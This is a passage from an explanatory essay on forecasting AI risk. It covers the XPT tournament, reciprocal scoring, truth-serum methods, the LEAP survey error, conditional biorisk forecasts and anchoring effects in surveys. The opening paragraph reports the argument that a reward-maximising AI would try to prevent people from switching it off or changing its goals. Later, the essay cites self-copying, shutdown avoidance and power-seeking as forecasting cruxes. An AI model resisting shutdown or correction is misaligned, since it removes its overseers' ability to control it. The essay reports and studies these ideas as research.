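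People with high estimates replied that an AI system could cause human extinction without aiming to kill anyone. In one team's example, a system trying to stop metal corroding might remove oxygen from the atmosphere. They argued that a system built to maximise some reward would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goals. If it could improve itself, it might invent weapons that nobody has thought of, so they were not very reassured by the lack of a convincing plan for extinction today. They added that one careless developer might be enough to cause such a disaster.

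The possible survival of remote villages can't explain most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters, because the experts' estimate is already 5.6 times as high for a catastrophe, which up to 90% of humanity could survive.

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive don't explain most of the gap either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and still six times afterwards. Only 21 to 23 experts answered, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once AGI exists.

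Months of discussion barely reduced the disagreement. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions where they were unlikely to be proved wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

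Participants also offered more ordinary explanations. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads, and a third wondered whether team loyalty had made people stubborn. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to persuade others or be persuaded.

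People could also reasonably keep their original estimates. If both sides already knew the main arguments, hearing them again gave them little reason to change their minds. The tournament could provide more arguments but no new observations of advanced AI.

### Reciprocal scoring

To reward careful answers before the outcome is known, researchers have to score them against something else. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to do this. The simplest is to pay people when their answers match other people's. In Lehmann's example, players label a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species but doubts that anyone else will does better by typing "lynx", so the organiser never gets the more precise answer.

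Reciprocal scoring uses a group instead of a single partner. Forecasters predict the median forecast of a separate reference group, and the closest predictions earn the most. If everyone expects the reference group to work hard at finding the right answer, the best way to predict its median may be to do the same.

In a version with squared penalties, someone who predicts 3% when the reference median is 1% receives a penalty of $(0.03 - 0.01)^2 = 0.0004$. Suppose Ann has found an argument that convinces her that the risk is 10%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the reference group will also find it and say 10%, and that otherwise it will say 1%. Her best prediction is then 5.5%. If she thinks the group has only a 10% chance of finding the argument, her best prediction falls to 1.9%. The less likely she thinks the group is to find her argument, the closer her best prediction is to the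 conventional 1%, even though she believes the risk is 10%.

In the method's first experiment, reported in *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes, or to a control group. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. According to Lehmann's review, 1,284 people recruited online took part, and each had ten forecasting tasks.

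But the participants were predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters rather than a group like themselves, and that team's forecasts were scored against real outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Nobody can do the same for extinction by 2100, because the reference group's forecasts can't be scored in time either. Its members might all settle on a famous published number because they expect everyone else to do so.

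The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. A participant who put a risk at 10% could report that figure and still predict a median of 1%, so reporting her own view did not lower her score. However, the score measured how well she understood other forecasters and did not directly reward her for being right about AI.

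Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scores, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts, just five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

Before giving these people more weight, an analyst should ask why they scored well. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' answers, and superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The institute acknowledges that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Being able to predict the answers of people one talks to often may have little to do with estimating the risk from AI.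 Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows yet whether the link extends to long-range ones.

### Truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The first part of their score is

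$$\ln \frac{\text{actual share who gave the same answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. The second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

For example, a researcher asks 100 people whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 1%. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, and 40% do. Those who said yes score $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$ on the first part, and those who said no score $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$.

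This encourages honesty because people often treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yes answers than someone who believes it is no. The person who believes yes therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, which gives them a reason to answer yes.

The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. It also assumes that the other participants answer honestly. In the XPT, people seem to have started from very different beliefs about how easily the world can change, so the assumption of shared background beliefs looks doubtful. Lehmann also warns that participants can sometimes collude to manipulate the rewards from schemes that compare their answers.

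Someone with a rare insight can still score better by hiding it. Suppose they expect 2% of the group to share it, while the group predicts that 4% will. They would score $\ln(0.02/0.04) = -0.69$ for answering honestly and $\ln(0.98/0.96) = 0.02$ for giving the conventional answer.

A related rule uses the same two questions to choose an answer for the whole group, without paying anyone. It selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a higher share than people predicted. Suppose 65% of a group say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predicted that 75% would. The rule selects "no", which received 35% of the answers instead of the predicted 25%. That is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works here because people who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia, while most of those who say Philadelphia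 don't realise it is a common mistake.

This rule works when the better-informed people also understand the mistake that most others make. That may not be true of AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that XPT participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. For example, 30% of a panel might think the risk is above 1% and expect 60% of the panel to agree, while the other 70% expect only 25% to think so. The average prediction is then 35.5%, higher than the actual 30%, so the rule selects the low-risk answer. It would do so even if the worried minority were right about AI and had misjudged the panel only because most of their colleagues are worried too.

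Lehmann concludes that evidence that these methods make answers more honest is sparse and generally weak, partly because many participants can't follow how their answers affect their pay, and incentives they don't understand may not change what they do. Lehmann does not yet recommend using the methods in policy. However, in work by Atanasov and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, a simpler method related to reciprocal scoring improved judgements about low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did. This method scores each person against the crowd's combined forecast.

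### The disputed LEAP question

LEAP's organisers had trouble with a simpler metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will answer. In their survey, they described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

The first published report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the blogger titotal explains why this was wrong and credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the problem first. The experts had predicted a share of people, but the report treated their answers as the probability of an event, and a footnote described a third question, which was how likely the panel was to choose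 each scenario.

Take a panelist who is 60% sure that progress will be rapid. If it is, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it isn't, they expect 10% to choose it. They might reasonably give any of three answers:

- **60%**, if they think the question is about the probability of rapid progress.
- **90%**, if they give the single likeliest share.
- **58%**, if they give the expected share, $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 10\%$.

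LEAP scored this question with squared error, so 58% was the best answer. Its expected penalty was 0.154, compared with 0.256 for an answer of 90%. Under a penalty based on the absolute difference, 90% would have been best. Few panelists probably worked this out, especially since the question and its scenario descriptions took up three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it.

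The confusion makes little difference here, where the two figures are 58% and 60%, but it matters more at lower probabilities. If the same panelist thought rapid progress had only a 5% chance, the expected share would be 14%. The reported average of 23% would correspond to a belief of about 16% if every expert had reasoned in this way, but to 23% if they had all misread the question as one about probability. Nobody can recover the right figure from the answers alone.

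The institute corrected three passages, one of which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute's researchers defended asking experts about the panel because these predictions can be scored against the panel's future answers. Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn expert, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say.

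Bob's prediction still mixes a belief about AI with a belief about his colleagues. One person might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because they think the panel will answer more or less at random. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel. This seems clearly better, because most readers want the direct answers, even though they can't be scored, and the added questions would still show who understands the panel.

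Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, but pointed out that few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that this was probably the one readers cared about most.

### Near-term accuracy as a guide

Instead of scoring people against one another, an analyst could trust whoever has been right so far. This didn't help much with the first 38 XPT questions to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' accuracy on these near-term questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were close to zero and not statistically significant.

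The study could easily have missed a real but modest relationship. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck on these 38 questions. The expected correlation in the data would then be about 0.16. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss this one more than 40% of the time. The questions also covered subjects as different as hydrogen prices and mathematics contests, and accuracy on one may be a poor guide to accuracy on the other.

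Given the null result, sceptics still can't claim that the best near-term forecasters shared their view of the long-term risks. Worried experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks don't settle the matter either, because someone can be right that AI will win a mathematics medal and wrong about what a much more capable system would do to people.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The outcomes will help to compare forecasts made eight years ahead, but accuracy over eight years would not establish accuracy over 78.

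### Biorisk if AI matches virologists

Conditional forecasts link evaluation results to the risk of catastrophe. Forecasters can estimate now how likely a catastrophe is if an evaluation produces a given result, and how likely it is if it doesn't. When the evaluation is done, they can adopt the estimate that applies.

The clearest example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%. They then considered 13 possible advances in AI. The median rose to about 1.5% for several of these, including one in which AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions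 about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach this level until after 2030. The institute tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

Someone who held exactly the median views should therefore raise their estimate of the risk for 2028 to 1.5%, unless they have learned something else in the meantime. But the result only tested their forecast of when AI would pass the test, not the 1.5% estimate.

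The experts may also have pictured a more broadly capable system than o3. Someone who expects AI to match top virologists in the 2030s probably imagines a system with other strong abilities too, perhaps including guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. o3 reached the same score without clearly having those abilities. An expert could reasonably conclude that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought, and leave their estimate near 0.3%. That may be good judgement, but it makes the original conditional forecast much less useful as a commitment.

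There is a hint that forecasters did respond in this way. Parry and colleagues surveyed a second group about a similar outbreak in 2028. The survey took place after August 2025, when AI had already passed the virologists' level, yet the median was again 0.3% before the forecasters learned the results of the Active Site trial. The event also included outbreaks that did at least \$1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have made the estimate higher. But the groups had different members, and some of the second group may not have known about o3.

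Observing epidemics would test the 1.5% estimate more directly, but very slowly. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by odds of only about 1.13 to 1.

Estimates are probably more useful when they depend on conditions closer to the harm, and trials with beginners can check some of those conditions. The same experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards against misuse and companies that make DNA had to screen customers and orders. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a separate model, which assumes a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza,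 together with significant results in a study of operational risk. It concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median estimates, with a lot of uncertainty.

### Automated AI research

METR and the institute used conditional forecasts to locate a disagreement about AI speeding up its own development. In the pilot, eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

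The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5 because the superforecasters raised their estimates. AI performance on month-long research projects is therefore a promising thing to measure, at least for these 18 people.

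AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench made little difference to the forecasts. Many participants already expected this by 2027, and seeing an expected result can't change a forecast much. For example, if a superforecaster gives rapid acceleration an 8% chance and the benchmark result a 95% chance, seeing that result can't raise the 8% above about 8.4%.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what would happen next. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. When asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so a large gap remained.

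Part of the trouble was that participants interpreted the same condition differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split. Many superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent sudden changes in energy use, even with AGI. If the acceleration occurs, METR will learn which group's probability for it was better, but the two groups may still disagree about what it implies.

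With so few participants, one person changing an answer can shift the medians a lot. All the experts also had some experience forecasting AI trends, so they were not typical AI researchers.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried experts. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

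The sceptics' median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments they heard during the project weren't why they changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and were likely to change people's minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

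Yet the institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. For the sceptics, one point would be a big change of mind. If a demonstration made them ten times as worried, their estimate would rise from 0.12% to 1.2%, which closes the gap by about one point. The worried group could close it by the same amount by moving from 20% to 19%.

A single question can therefore do little, and several would help only if they didn't all measure the same thing. For *Conditional Trees*, a separate project on finding informative questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 candidate questions. Questions that matter to both sides are also hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's best cruxes were mostly about research on aligning AI systems' goals with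 human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

The two groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by then. The sceptics' median estimate was a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group's was 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected it in 2450.

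These dates reflect different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from what happened to large mammals when humans reached their continents. One commenter on the institute's post argued that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument, so the worried group may rely on theory because of the position it has to defend. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group's failure to move proven forecasters even to 1% or 2% is strong evidence against its argument. But those forecasters earned their records mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two, where expecting slow change is usually a good strategy.

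For both groups, one of the most informative signs would be whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk. Such a change would be informative if the peers had seen new evidence, but much less so if they were mainly responding to one another.

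## Anchoring on question formats and reference numbers

Months of debate hardly changed the XPT participants' estimates of extinction risk. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public again in a different format, they lowered their estimates by a factor of more than half a million. This looks like an extreme case of anchoring, in which a number or format people have in front of them influences the estimates they give.

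Survey respondents usually all see the same question format. If the format pulls their answers in the same direction, a larger sample doesn't reduce the resulting bias.

### Why an irrelevant number changes an estimate

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In front of each participant, they spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. That 20-point difference was 36% of the 55-point gap between the anchors. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

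In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw $8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$ and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. This fits the multiplication task, where the students had time for only the first few steps, but it explains the wheel less well, since people who were paid for accuracy had a reason to keep adjusting. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later found that rewards do help when people choose their own starting point, such as 1776 when working out the year George Washington became president.

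A second explanation is selective recall. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked some people whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and others whether it cost more or less than 20,000. The first group was then quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes", while the second was quicker to recognise words such as "Golf". Judging whether a value is above or below a number seems to bring to mind facts that fit that number. Someone who has just considered whether the risk from AI is above 10% may therefore think first of ways AI could go wrong.

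People may also read the format as a hint. In a 1985 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, German adults reported how much television they watched each day. Only 16% reported more than two and a half hours when that was the highest answer on the scale, compared with 38% when "up to two and a half hours" was the lowest. Respondents probably assumed that the middle of the scale was normal. This can't explain why the wheel affected answers, since people believed it was random, but it may matter more in AI surveys, where respondents reasonably assume that the organisers know something about the subject.

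### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates for its public survey, which ran alongside the XPT. Most were from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who worked on the project. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

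The institute then surveyed the same group again, first showing them ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It asked them to estimate each risk by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are respectively 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

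The second survey changed both the scale and the examples, so the two results can't show how much each change contributed. The scale could matter because people who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest above zero, 1%, is 150,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million. The examples could matter just as much, and the new medians were suspiciously close to the 1 in 10 million given for a future president.

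Some evidence suggests that the examples contributed to the 600,000-fold drop. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that his team repeated the survey without the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have wanted to convey that the risk was very low. Karger gave no figures for this follow-up, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the examples. A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups, who would answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples.

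Neither format is obviously right. Percentages probably do push tiny probabilities upwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", which Baron and colleagues proposed in 2014. Forecasts near 0% have more room to err upwards than downwards. If two people believe a risk is 0.5% and err by one percentage point in opposite directions, one answers 1.5% and the other, who can't go below zero, answers 0%, so their mean is 0.75%.

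Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. She may have meant only that the risk was fairly low. Someone with the same attitude who was thinking of lottery odds could easily have said one in a million.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The XPT results give some support for this, since superforecasters gave very small numbers even on a percentage scale. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

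Even a smaller effect could be enormous. If the new format lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate would be about 1 in 33,000. Experts also differ a lot in how they use small numbers. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Real disagreement about AI presumably explains some of that range, but it's hard to believe that anyone has the evidence to distinguish 1 in 100 billion from 1 in a billion.

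### Asking for a year or a probability

The research organisation AI Impacts has tested another kind of question format on AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. For questions about timing, a randomly chosen half of the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

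One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 34 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within 17 years. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

This 17-year gap is larger than the change that made the survey famous, when the combined forecast for the same milestone moved 13 years closer, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The format can't explain that change, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. But someone who compares a fixed-years survey with another organisation's fixed-probabilities survey could easily mistake a difference in format for a change of opinion.

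Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, write that they don't know which version is more accurate. Fixed probabilities may suggest that the milestone will happen, since respondents have to name a time by which it is 90% likely. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it will never happen can't name such a time. Fixed years are also suggestive, because listing 10, 20 and 50 years makes 50 look like a reasonable time to wait.

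An experiment on topics other than AI risk gives a modest reason to prefer asking forecasters for values at fixed probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. People either divided 100% among fixed ranges, from "less than 80" roubles to "95 or more", or gave their own values for five fixed probabilities. The correlation between individuals' accuracy scores in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 when they used fixed probabilities and 0.26 when they used fixed ranges, even though each format was used for different questions in the fifth survey.

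Fixed probabilities therefore seem better for identifying who forecasts well. They also don't reveal the range of answers the organisers consider plausible. But Zhu and colleagues used a different scoring rule for each format and measured the consistency of people's scores, so the result doesn't show that 17 years is a better forecast than 34. Some participants also gave their five values in the wrong order, which suggests the format confused them.

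AI Impacts found an even larger gap when it asked about jobs instead of tasks. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap of almost 70 years can't be attributed to that one word, because the questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of obstacles to automation.

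AI Impacts also varied its questions about extinction. These are the 2023 results:

| Outcome | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run impact, if it exists | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

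Losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Given the spread of answers in 2023, a difference of 3.2 percentage points between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Selective recall is a plausible explanation, since the question about losing control describes how the disaster could happen. The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the effect, because many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

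The last question in the table has the lowest mean, although it should have the highest because it covers more kinds of bad outcome and assumes that very capable AI exists. Respondents to this question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them to assign some probability to the good ones.

These effects are small next to a factor of 600,000. But AI Impacts asked for percentages in all four cases, so we can't tell from the results how the same researchers would have answered in odds. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training might partly protect their respondents. They also note that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which makes it seem unlikely that their estimates would fall to one in millions.

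### LEAP's three scenarios

The answer options can also act as an anchor. LEAP gave panelists three scenarios for 2030, with no option for less progress than the slow one. A critic objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and resolve most customer complaints, while robots in some homes can load a dishwasher.

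One of LEAP's researchers replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that *best matched* the state of AI, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher added that panelists could understand this, and that the survey had other questions for people interested in extreme outcomes. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

This answers the objection that the options left out some futures, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. A panelist may still treat the slow scenario as the organisers' idea of a disappointing decade and raise their own expectations, even if that scenario turns out to be too pessimistic.

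The number of options may also affect the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whichever categories they see. Suppose a panelist believes rapid progress has a 10% chance but gives an answer halfway between that and an even split across the scenarios. With three scenarios, the answer is 21.7%. Adding a fourth scenario with hardly any progress lowers it to 17.5%, although the panelist's beliefs haven't changed.

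The average expert predicted that 28% of the panel would choose "slow", but this figure doesn't show whether the menu had an effect. LEAP could find out by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option. Its researchers had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but worried that longer questions would tire people and make their answers worse. In late 2025 the same researcher said that LEAP was testing the effects of framing and would publish more about them.

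The Delphi study has a similar weakness, because its 272 experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Someone who had no idea and split the points evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%, which is close to the highest average in the study.

### Outdated reference values

Forecasters need to know where things stand now, so organisers often supply a current figure. Forecasters should take the figure into account if it is correct, but an outdated one can mislead all of them at once.

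AI Digest's survey for 2025 gave the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as \$4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the rate was about \$6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was \$16 billion, and the outcome was \$30.4 billion.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure in the survey. Applying the same growth to the correct figure gives

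$$\frac{16}{4.7} \times 6.4 \approx 21.8$$

or \$21.8 billion. The forecast would then have been \$5.8 billion higher, which is about 40% of the \$14.4 billion miss. This is arithmetic, not an experiment, because nobody gave a second group the correct figure. It assumes that respondents chose a growth rate and multiplied. On Epoch AI's lower estimate of \$19.2 billion, the outdated figure explains only 22% of the miss.

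Even 40% may be too high if some respondents noticed the figure's age and allowed for it. Only 33 written explanations are available, and most don't make the calculation clear. Nine clearly referred to the annual rate and two to total revenue during the year, which would be lower for a fast-growing company.

Respondents guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified even though the survey initially gave them an outdated, lower reference value. AI Digest first listed the best score as 55% and updated it to about 72% several weeks after the survey opened. Some respondents still started from 55% in their explanations. The old number may have lowered some forecasts, but other arguments had a greater effect, such as the belief that AI companies would train their models specifically for the test.

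The survey's additional information implied a maximum possible RE-Bench score of about 1.82, but a few respondents forecast higher scores. People may overlook a useful reference value if it isn't next to the question.

### Polls, markets and live groups

Polls are the most exposed to these effects, because the organiser chooses the scale, the options and the background figures, and respondents can't correct these choices for one another. But polls are also the easiest method to test, since an organiser can randomly assign people to different versions with almost no extra work.

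Traders can profit by correcting a misleading price, for example by selling a contract whose opening price is too high. But if the contract pays out in 2100, that trade can earn less than a bank account would, so an arbitrary opening price may persist even if nobody finds it persuasive.

Market organisers also choose the wording and thresholds of the contracts. A market that offers "before 2030", "2030 to 2035" and "after 2035" gives traders the same hint about plausible dates as a survey with those options.

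In a swarm, participants can choose only among the answers on the screen. If the lowest is 1%, the group can't settle on one in a million, even if every member believes it. People in conversation can remove an anchor, because someone who knows that a revenue figure is out of date can tell the others. Members of a Delphi panel can do the same in written comments between rounds. But both kinds of group may also accept a shared starting point without question, such as the 25% baseline success rate that both malware panels received. No published experiment appears to have compared how strongly the same anchor affects polls, markets and live groups.

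### Testing the remedies

Randomising the question format is the best-tested precaution, but it only measures the format's effect on answers and doesn't remove it. AI Impacts combined the answers from its two versions with equal weight, which gives a date between the two groups' answers. That is a reasonable compromise when the answers are 17 and 34 years, but not for the public's estimates of AI-caused extinction, which were 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other. The mean of those estimates is 1% and the geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000, and nothing suggests that respondents really believe either figure. Publishing both original results would be better.

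Showing people known probabilities may improve their forecasts, if the examples cover a wide enough range. Karger tried this on Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. She first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the correct figure at around 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure raised her estimate and made it much more accurate, but this is only one person's answer to one question.

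Researchers can run larger tests because they know how often people die from lightning or falling fridges. Karger described an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of rare events than others. It had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. The institute had also named better methods for low-probability forecasts as a research aim in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

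A reader's comment in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking first for the order of magnitude, such as whether a risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more precise number. This avoids giving people an example to copy, although the list of ranges could also become an anchor. The comment also suggests showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts the extinction risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would see that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could revise either number. These ideas sound sensible, but the comment includes no test of them.

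Even a method that works for lightning might not work for AI, because lightning has a base rate. Karger suggests testing questions between the two, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. Forecasters could still start from a base rate, but they would also have to judge how far technology might change it.

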